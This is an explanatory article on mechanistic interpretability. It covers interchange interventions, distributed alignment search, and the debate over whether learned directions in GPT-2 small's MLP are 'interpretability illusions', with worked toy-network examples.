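# When a variable inside a neural network can be intervened on in more than one place

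## How an intervention tests a claim about a network's internal variables

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which algorithms trained neural networks carry out. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its *state*. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these numbers, but reading them doesn't show what they represent. Researchers therefore propose hypotheses, such as "when this model adds two numbers, the state at a middle layer holds the carry digit", and test them by changing the state and observing the output.

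To change a network's internal state, an experimenter first has to pick a *site*, which Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) define in *PLOT* as a location in the network plus a set of coordinates there. The location might be one layer's state at one word of the input, and the coordinates might be a single neuron, a group of neurons, a learned direction or the whole state. Often several sites pass the same test, and they can imply different accounts of the computation. The explanation is then not *identifiable*, a term from statistics that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for an explanation that is the only one consistent with the evidence and the stated assumptions. They found many explanations that fit perfectly even in very small networks.

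### Claims as counterfactuals

The test treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each may take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. In a network, the variables are neurons and the mechanisms come from the weights. In an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, the *high-level variables* might be the input digits, the carry and the digits of the answer. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by fixing the variable at some value, while the mechanisms downstream compute as usual.

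So the claim about the carry digit is stronger than a claim that the state and the carry are correlated. A *probe*, a second, small model trained to read the carry from the state, could succeed even if no later layer used that information. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) regard this limit as fundamental. The causal claim is counterfactual. If the carry had been 1 instead of 0, with everything else the same, the tens digit of the answer would have been one higher.

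Nobody knows in advance which numbers inside the network mean "carry = 1", so the experimenter copies them from another run. For example, the *base input* could be 42 + 35, which has no carry, and the *source input* could be 48 + 36, which has one. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the state at the site, then runs it on the base, overwrites the site with the recorded values, and lets the network finish. This is called *patching* or an *interchange intervention*. The same swap in the algorithm keeps the digits of 42 + 35 but takes the carry from 48 + 36, which gives 87. The correct answers to the two sums are 77 and 84, so a network that outputs 87 after patching has passed a fairly demanding test.

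*Whole-state patching* overwrites everything at a location, so there is nothing to learn or select. It is simple, but it also copies whatever else the source state contains, and at a late layer the network may simply output 84. Testing a claim about the carry alone usually requires a smaller site.

An *alignment* assigns each high-level variable to a site. In the formal version that Geiger and colleagues give, it divides the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the neurons that the algorithm ignores. Each aligned group also gets a function that translates its neural values into values of the variable. The algorithm is then a *constructive causal abstraction* of the network if two routes always lead to the same place:

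intervene on the network, then translate the result = translate the intervention, then carry it out on the algorithm

This has to hold for every input and every intervention that the alignment can translate. *Causal abstraction* is the general name for relations of this kind.

Trained networks seldom meet such a standard exactly. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of patching tests in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Ideally, the tests cover every pair of base and source inputs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A toy task with four objects, each in one of three shapes, has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs. For language models, researchers can test only a sample of pairs. Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA supports an alignment on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

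### An alignment that fails and one that passes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It computes logical AND. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons combine them:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, which counts as True if it is above zero. The hidden layer's coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the layer only rotates the plane of inputs by 20 degrees.

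| Input [x₁, x₂] | H₁ | H₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The proposed algorithm has a variable V₁ that copies x₁, a variable V₂ that copies x₂, and an output that is True when both are 1. The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. We can test it by using [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, and replacing the base value of V₁ with its source value. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ stays at 1, so the output should be True. In the network, H₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and H₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False, so the alignment fails. None of the four inputs produces this patched state.

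We can now rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees before swapping anything, and call the new coordinates Y₁ and Y₂. This undoes what the layer did, so Y₁ equals x₁ and Y₂ equals x₂. The base state becomes (0, 1) and the source state becomes (1, 1). Copying Y₁ from source to base gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, or True. The network and inputs are the same as before, and only the coordinates have changed.

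Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and testing each pair once for each of the two variables gives 32 tests. The rotated alignment passes all 32, while the neuron alignment fails two, for an IIA of 93.75%. An alignment can therefore score above 90% even when its coordinates are 20 degrees off.

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues used a different AND network, in which each hidden neuron also receives a little of the other neuron's input. It too is right on all four inputs, but it fails six of the 32 tests when each variable is aligned with one neuron, giving an IIA of 81.25%. They raised the IIA to 100% with one training update on a failed swap. A linear change of coordinates that separates the two inputs would also pass every test, without changing the original weights. IIA therefore depends on both the network and the alignment.

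### From single neurons to learned directions

Early work of this kind looked for groups of neurons, which seemed the natural parts of a network. But many neurons help represent several concepts, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers now generally consider it too strong to assume that each high-level variable has its own neurons. There is also little theoretical reason to expect this in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their main internal vector could use any set of axes equally well. Trained transformers do favour some axes, but only as a statistical tendency that falls far short of one neuron per concept. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this tendency to Adam, a common training algorithm.

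If the right coordinates are not the neurons, someone has to find them. An *alignment map* is an invertible change of coordinates that the experimenter makes before patching part of a state. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced along with the rotated AND example, learns such a map from data:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many coordinates, k, the variable may occupy.
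2. Run the network on a base and a source input and record both states.
3. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them without changing lengths or angles.
4. Overwrite k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's values.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish.
6. Compare the output with the label that the algorithm gives for the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error.

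The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. If the columns of a matrix W are the k chosen directions, steps 3 to 5 come down to one formula:

new state = base state + W Wᵀ (source state − base state)

Wᵀ measures how the two states differ along the chosen directions, and W adds that difference to the base state. The part of the base state at right angles to those directions doesn't change. Gradient descent trains the directions to make the swap produce the counterfactual answer, whether or not the network relies on them in ordinary use.

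Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), are either both equal or both unequal. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair is equal. In the first of three layers, with 16 neurons and eight rotated coordinates for each equality, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. These are the best of three runs, scored on the same data that trained the rotation, but the gap is wide. The layer also mattered. The same search gave 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, which is chance level, presumably because the network had merged the two comparisons by then.

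A second search, run inside the subspace that the first had found, tested what the learned directions contained. In the equality network, it could not recover the identity of an individual object (IIA of 0.51), which suggests that the subspace encodes the relation itself. The result was different for BERT, an older language model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that scored 1.00 for "the first word entails the second", but the second search found the identity of a single word inside it, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The paper concluded that the subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than the entailment relation, a possibility that the score of 1.00 had not ruled out.

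Later researchers have applied DAS to much larger models. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits work from 2023 with making it practical for large language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama, Meta's family of language models. DAS leaves the choice of layer to the experimenter, so searching a large model means fitting many rotations and comparing them. The experimenter also chooses how much freedom to give the alignment map. The map is usually a rotation, but some researchers allow any invertible linear map. Sutter and colleagues warn that if the map can be any invertible function, every network passes the test for every algorithm.

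### Transformers and the indirect object task

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Part of the output comes from *attention heads*, which move information between positions. The rest comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

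Much of that study concerns *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task of naming the person who receives something. If a sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and goes on "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. They measured this preference by the *logit difference*, the right name's raw score minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56. They traced the behaviour to a *circuit* (a subset of the model's components) of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and mark it as a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) act at the final position, where they steer the Name Mover Heads away from John. The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the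 output.

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when every head outside it is fixed at an average value. It is specific to the model rather than the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work that found a different circuit for IOI in the Pythia models. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

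### When several sites pass

Suppose two sites both pass the test for the same variable. They are compatible descriptions of one mechanism if a single, more detailed account includes both and correctly predicts the result of every intervention, including interventions on both at once. They are rivals if the accounts built on them predict different outputs for some intervention, even one that nobody has run. Méloux and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which two explanations conflict, once the behaviour to explain and the method are fixed, if they posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different subspaces. That standard makes sense for counting explanations, but it would make two layers rivals even where the later one only receives what the earlier one passes on.

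Layers often pass values on to later layers. In the IOI circuit, Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads record the position of the first "John" at the second "John", and S-Inhibition Heads then copy this information to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal at the earlier heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. So the model stores John's position in at least two places, in different layers and at different tokens.

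In the theory of causal abstraction, *marginalization* removes a variable and links its causes directly to its effects. From the chain "input → early copy → late copy → output", an analyst can remove either copy and still have a true, shorter account. A joint intervention can show the order of the copies by patching the early site while holding the late site at its base value. If the early copy affects the output only through the late copy, the patch should then have no effect on the output. The short and long accounts are compatible but not equivalent. By Sun and Toneva's criterion, two interpretations are equivalent only if every model that implements one also implements the other, and a network that implements the account with one intermediate step need not implement the account with two.

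Copies of a variable can also exist in parallel. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. They also describe a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins the results with an OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so an analyst who finds one may stop there. An analyst who switches off one circuit at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither matters. The correct account includes both circuits and the OR, so it would be wrong to attribute the behaviour to either circuit alone.

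This is why they also ask that a circuit be *complete*, meaning that it should keep matching the full model as they disable more of its parts. Their own circuit passed when they disabled random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. It failed when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between circuit and model, probably because the circuit leaves out parallel structure. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

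A single hidden state can also contain several sites for the same variable, because the same list of numbers can be divided along different axes. In a small example, the AND network's alignment still passes all 32 tests if the hidden state is rotated back by 17 or 23 degrees instead of 20. For the base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], the outputs are 0.04 at 17 degrees, 0.08 at 20 and 0.11 at 23, which all count as True because they are above zero. These are hardly competing sites, since the three angles pick out nearly the same direction. The raw outputs also identify the exact angle, because the patched network matches the 0.08 it gives on a real [1, 1] only at 20 degrees.

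In a large model, the candidates may differ much more. One direction may carry a value that later layers use on ordinary inputs. Another may combine a direction that only separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that pushes the output, and Sutter and colleagues show that such a combination can also pass the intervention test. They consider a match under intervention necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. The two accounts conflict because they imply different answers about whether the output would change if an experimenter altered only the part of the state that separates the inputs.

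## Several directions that all seem to hold one variable: a three-unit network and GPT-2 small

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how a combination of two unrelated directions can pass an intervention test, then reports a direction of the same sort in GPT-2 small. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that the direction was not an illusion, and they based part of their argument on the same three-unit network.

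### Four directions with the same effect

The network takes a single number x. Its hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output weights them by w = (0, 2, 1), so the network returns its input: 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The algorithm to test has one high-level variable, which stores x and determines the output. Testing it requires choosing which part of the hidden state to align with that variable.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and whole-state patching moves the output from 1 to 5. For a patch along one direction d, a vector of length 1, the DAS formula becomes:

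new state = base state + [d · (source state − base state)] d

The dot is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. When x rises by 1, the hidden state changes by Δ = (1, 0, 1), so the two states here differ by 4Δ. The patch moves the base state by 4(Δ · d) along d, and each unit of that movement changes the output by w · d. Whole-state patching changes the output by 4, so

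share of the full effect = (w · d)(Δ · d)

Both factors have to be nonzero. The state must move along d when the input changes, and the output must change when the state moves along d.

| Direction d | Δ · d | w · d | Share of full effect | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the first unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), the second unit | 0 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
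| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 1 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Four directions give exactly the full effect for every pair of inputs, so each has an IIA of 100%. These directions are far apart, unlike the rotations of 17, 20 and 23 degrees in the AND network, which were small variations on one direction. The third unit is at right angles to (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the last two directions in the table are 72 degrees apart. Infinitely many other directions also work, since any direction (d₁, d₂, d₃) gives the full effect if (d₁ − d₂)² = d₃(d₁ + 2d₂). One example is (5, 2, 1)/√30. Some directions give more than the full effect, up to about twice as much.

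The directions in the last two rows would work in any linear network. One is w scaled to length 1, the direction to which the output responds most strongly. The other is Δ scaled to length 1, the direction in which the input moves the state. Substituting either into the formula gives w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves an approximate version of this result for language models, which holds when all the test pairs share one output direction.

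Every input to this network leaves the first and third units equal and the second at zero. Of the four patched states that give an output of 5, only (5, 0, 5), which comes from the patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2, fits that pattern. A rule that required patched states to fit it would exclude the third unit, because patching that unit gives (1, 0, 5), a state no input produces. Yet both sides of the dispute treat the third unit as an obviously faithful place to find x.

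### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda accept the third unit but object to (1, 1, 0)/√2 because of how the patch produces its effect. They call a direction *causally disconnected* if no value along it ever changes the output, and *dormant* if exchanging values between real inputs barely changes the output, although some other value would change it. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is zero on every input, even though it has the largest weight of the three.

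Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. The source state lies further along this direction than the base state only because the first unit holds 5 instead of 1. The patch splits this difference of 4 equally between the two units, adding 2 to each. The change to the first unit has no effect on the output, but the second unit has a weight of 2, so its change adds 4. The patch therefore uses the first unit's information about the source to change the output through the second unit, although patching either unit alone does nothing. The third unit, which carried the signal before the patch, still holds its base value of 1.

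A direction at angle α from the first unit towards the second has a share of 2 cos α sin α, or sin 2α, so only an equal mixture reaches the full effect within this plane. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture is best whenever the dormant coordinate is constant across the inputs. An optimizer that searches for the strongest patch will tend to find that mixture if it is available.

This looks like a clear case against (1, 1, 0)/√2, but it depends on describing the hidden state by its original three units. Consider instead three axes at right angles to one another:

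- (1, 1, 0)/√2
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which is disconnected, because its dot product with w is zero
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which is dormant, because its dot product with Δ is zero

In these coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the signal by itself, and the third unit is a mixture of the other two axes, with coefficients of about −0.82 and 0.58. The argument against (1, 1, 0)/√2 now applies equally to the third unit.

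Makelov and colleagues point out the rotation themselves and call the distinction between the directions artificial in the three-unit network. They argue that in a real transformer the same rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because attention heads and feed-forward layers have so far been found to do different things. The case for an illusion therefore depends more on GPT-2 small than on the three-unit network.

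### A learned direction in GPT-2 small

The IOI task suited the purpose because Wang and colleagues had already mapped its circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), act on the Name Mover Heads, in layers 9 to 11, through a signal in the residual stream. That signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. This position has only two possible values, so one direction could plausibly hold it.

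Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this direction at two sites. Both were at the final position, between the heads that add the signal and the heads that use it. One was the residual stream after layer 8, which has 768 coordinates. The other was inside layer 8's feed-forward network, or *MLP*, which has 3,072 hidden units. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP, which made it a good place to look for a misleading result.

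The MLP's hidden units affect the rest of the model only through a matrix, W_out, that turns their 3,072 values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect. These causally disconnected dimensions make up the *null space* of W_out, and the dimensions at right angles to it make up the *row space*. Any direction is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part. If a direction owes its effect to the mixture seen in the three-unit network, patching along its row-space part alone should have a much smaller effect than patching along the whole direction.

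In each test pair, the base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names at the start. In both, John then gives something away and "Mary" is the right completion. A patch that transfers the position signal should make the Name Mover Heads attend to the wrong name, so that the model answers "John". The directions came from two sentence templates, and the test used a third, with new names, objects and places.

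The main score was the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference, which averaged about 3.3 before patching. A reduction of 100% gives the two names equal logits, and 200% fully reverses the preference. The second score was interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model answered with the wrong name, as intended.

| Patch | MLP: reduction | MLP: accuracy | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: accuracy |
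|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Intervening on a single learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference for "Mary", but replacing the MLP's entire hidden state slightly strengthens that preference. Removing the null-space part of the learned direction reduces the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, even though that part has no effect by itself.

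The language model differs here from the three-unit network, where patching the whole state had the full effect. A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz is closer. In it, the input moves the state along (1, 0), and the output responds only to (0, 1). Patching the whole state does nothing, because the input changes the state only in a direction that doesn't affect the output. Yet a patch along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, has an effect of ½. No part of this state carries the variable to the output on ordinary inputs, so there is no third unit that the diagonal could be swapped with.

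Further measurements fit this explanation. The null-space and row-space parts of the MLP direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part. Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction that matters most to the Name Mover Heads. This contribution depends only weakly on the name order before the patch, but strongly and with the opposite sign afterward.

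The MLP may represent name position in many dimensions, which a single direction would be too narrow to capture, so the paper also trained 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, the reduction rose to 62% and the accuracy to 13%. Each of the 100 directions was then split into its null-space and row-space parts, and the 200-dimensional space spanned by these parts was patched. This larger patch no longer ties the disconnected directions to the dormant ones, and with it the reduction fell to 17% and the accuracy to 2%. The same operation in the residual stream changed the scores little, from 190% and 89% to 200% and 86%.

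### Why they accept the direction in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues consider the learned direction in the residual stream highly faithful to the model's computation, both because of its larger effect and because they found a similar direction without DAS. They calculated this second direction, the *gradient direction*, by finding the change to the stream that would most shift the attention of three Name Mover Heads from one name to the other. Patching along it reduces the logit difference by 111.5%. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction is 0.78, whereas the similarity between two random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be only a few hundredths.

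They also measured the contributions of upstream attention heads and MLPs along the DAS direction. Only the contributions of the S-Inhibition Heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal, differed between the two name orders.

The null-space test was harder to apply here, because every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component. They instead used the 192 dimensions through which the three Name Mover Heads form their queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. About 91% of the DAS direction's length lies in this subspace, compared with half for a random direction. Removing the rest barely changes the effect, as the table shows. The choice of heads comes from the earlier circuit analysis, so the test depends on that analysis being right.

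The conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds Atticus Geiger, the lead developer of DAS, as a co-author and gives a more general argument. The residual stream is a bottleneck, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. The paper concludes that the accepted directions cannot be dormant, because no earlier component could activate them by a route that bypasses the patch. (The toy network in this version has a weight of −2 in place of 2, so the direction at issue becomes (1, −1, 0)/√2.)

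The bottleneck alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The three-unit layer is also a bottleneck, with no route around it, yet its second unit is dormant. A bottleneck guarantees only that the real carrier of the signal is somewhere inside it. The agreement with the gradient direction and the link to the S-Inhibition Heads are better evidence that DAS found that carrier.

### An effect that depends on where the layer is

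If the MLP plays no part in the task, it may seem a remarkable coincidence that it contains a direction with such an effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is close to inevitable. Suppose that some heads add a feature to the residual stream along a direction v, that later heads respond to v, and that an MLP lies between them. Two things then follow:

1. Some direction in the MLP's hidden state pushes its output along v. W_out has fewer outputs than inputs and, in practice, full rank, so it can produce any output vector. If the MLP has no role in the task, this direction will be more or less dormant.
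2. Some direction in the null space of W_out separates the values of the feature. The MLP receives the residual stream as its input, the feature is present there, and the MLP's nonlinear step preserves enough of the geometry to keep the two classes apart.

Patching along the sum of the two directions appears to control the feature. The argument does not depend on what the MLP has learned. To check this, the researchers trained DAS on the hidden state of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of the real MLP. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the difference that the patch made to the random MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference by more than the original direction had.

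This is probably their most telling experiment. A random layer in the same place contains a direction with an even stronger effect, so the direction in the real MLP cannot reveal a mechanism that training had to build there. Researchers who search layer by layer for a variable should therefore expect to find a direction with some effect in every MLP between the components that produce the variable and those that use it.

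Makelov and colleagues take seriously another description of the same facts, in which the layer contains two mediators of the variable that always cancel out. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½ and the opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −½. Patching the whole state changes both and has no effect, while patching along one diagonal separates them. Some attention heads in language models do counteract others, but the researchers still think cancellation is the less likely account of the MLP. Strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and circuits tend to involve few components, so it would be surprising if every MLP along the route took part.

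### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the geometric argument but reject the word "illusion". They agree that such directions will be common in MLPs and describe them as simple facts about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues first object that faithful directions overlap the null space too. In the three-unit network, the null space contains every direction at right angles to w. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base input 1 and source input 5, patching along the whole direction gives 5, but they calculate that patching along the row-space part alone gives 1.8. This is a change of 0.8 instead of 4, or 20% of the full effect. They conclude that even this obviously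 faithful unit is an illusion by the null-space test.

The figure of 20% is correct for the unscaled vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45. But a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and the effect grows with the square of the length. Scaled to length 1, the vector becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, which has the full effect in the first table. According to a footnote in the reply, the code of Makelov and colleagues does rescale the parts, and this would make the gap even larger, but in this example rescaling closes the gap completely.

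| Direction | Effect of row-space part at its own length | Effect of row-space part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 40% | 100% |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 10% | 100% |

The counterexample therefore fails against the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it. But the same calculation shows that the test cannot detect the illusion in the network that was meant to illustrate it. The row space of a single output is a line, so all four directions have the same row-space part once that part is rescaled to length 1, and all four pass. Without rescaling, the test is misleading here, because (1, 1, 0)/√2 scores twice as high as the third unit.

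Unlike in the three-unit network, the row-space part of a direction in GPT-2 small could be strong or weak, because the row space of W_out has 768 dimensions. Length does not explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%, because rescaling a part of length 0.75 strengthens its patch by a factor of about 1.8, and the effect was still small.

The objection's broader point still holds despite the error. The earlier weights determine the directions in which inputs move the hidden state, and there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the null space of the later weights. In the toy network, (1, 0, 1)/√2 is the only direction whose patches change the output and still always give states that real inputs produce, yet 90% of its squared length lies in the null space. A large null-space part is therefore weak evidence against a direction. The better evidence against the MLP direction is that its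 effect collapses without that part and that patching the whole state has no comparable effect.

Wu and colleagues also treat the toy network as having several valid abstractions. Rotating the hidden state so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 become axes, while keeping the third unit as it is, gives three coordinates that contribute x, −x and x to the output. The network still copies its input, but it now computes x − x + x, and an analyst could align the variable with either positive copy. Wu and colleagues add that intervening on more of the hidden state can distinguish some abstractions, but that a complex enough network will probably still have several that are fully correct.

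The two positive copies behave independently. Patching both at once, again with inputs 1 and 5, gives the state (3, 2, 5) and an output of 9. If the network held one copy of x and nothing else of importance, the output would be 5, so that account is wrong. The account with three copies predicts 9. So does the account with a disconnected unit, a dormant unit and an active one, because the patch sets the dormant unit to 2, which adds 4 to the output, and the third unit adds 5.

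### How much the MLP direction really changes

The remaining objections concern GPT-2 small. Patches along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and the other MLP patches ranged from 0.0% to 0.2%. Wu and colleagues routinely see much higher values of IIA, the usual score for DAS. They saw about 85% for Alpaca, a larger language model, on a simple reasoning task. They would have read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, so in their view DAS was not misleading here.

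They also distrust the percentage reduction in the logit difference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%, although the model's output has barely changed. The arithmetic is right, but the logit difference here is much larger than in that example. A difference of 3.3 means the model favours "Mary" over "John" by about 27 to 1. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even though "Mary" remains the likely answer.

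Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about accuracy. Four heads add the position signal and three heads are mainly responsible for using it, so patching any single component will seldom flip the answer, but patching three components with effects as large as this one's would. Both scores are informative, and how serious the problem is depends partly on which one is used. A researcher who requires a high IIA would discard this MLP direction, while one who ranks components by their effect on the logits, as is common in circuit analysis, might well include it.

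The factual recall experiments gave stronger effects. In the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found MLP directions that changed the answer from one fact to another. Patching only the row-space part of a direction, or the whole MLP, again removed the effect. Makelov and colleagues link these patches to rank-one edits of the model's weights. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it supports only a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", which many directions could implement. This is a fair criticism of the factual experiment, but it doesn't apply to the IOI result, which used new names and a new template.

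Wu and colleagues then ran DAS on the IOI task and obtained similar numbers. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an IIA of about 70%, while a direction in that layer's MLP reached 4%. Most of the signal enters in layer 8. At the final position, IIA was about 11% in the stream before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention block, and 69% in the stream after it. No single head scored above zero, and the two that mattered most, heads 6 and 10, stayed below 20% even together, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads.

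Wu and colleagues infer from the low score in the MLP that its activations carry hardly any information about name position. But a failed intervention cannot show that the information is absent. The projections that Makelov and colleagues plotted show that the null-space part of their direction separates the two name orders well, so a probe could read the information there even though W_out does not pass it on. Wu and colleagues are right that such a plot cannot support a causal claim by itself.

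### What remains in dispute

In GPT-2 small, both sides locate the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and trace it to attention heads, and neither thinks the MLP supplies it on ordinary inputs. They disagree about how to interpret the effect that patching the MLP can produce. Makelov and colleagues think the patch creates a variable that the model does not use. Wu and colleagues consider Makelov and colleagues' evidence weak, but say that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

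The disagreement about the three-unit network is over what an explanation should cover. More patching can't settle it, because both sides already know the weights and can calculate the result of every possible intervention from them. The second unit is always zero on real inputs, so an explanation that covers only those inputs can leave it out. An explanation of how the network would respond to any change in its hidden state has to include the second unit and its weight of 2. Under either standard, an analyst can accurately report the effect of patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, but that effect alone doesn't show that the network stores x there and uses it.

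Tanyel and Ayvaz later proposed comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits. The MLP direction has an effect of 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole state, so by this standard the network itself produces none of the direction's effect. In the toy, however, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison reveals no problem. And in the residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is that of the variable. They consider it a matter of interpretation whether to call the excess an illusion or latent structure.

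They also prove that the effects of patching directions at right angles to one another add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching them all together. This is exact in a linear network, and it separates the toy network's four directions, which single patches could not. Adding a patch along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which has a share of −1, to a patch along either the third unit or (1, 1, 0)/√2 brings the total effect to zero. No such addition can weaken a patch along (0, 2, 1)/√5 or (1, 0, 1)/√2, because any direction at right angles to w or to Δ has a share of zero. Patching either of those two directions therefore transmits x however much more of the state the patch includes, whereas patching the third unit does so only if the rest of the state keeps its base values.

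## A network trained on XOR with its candidate explanations counted

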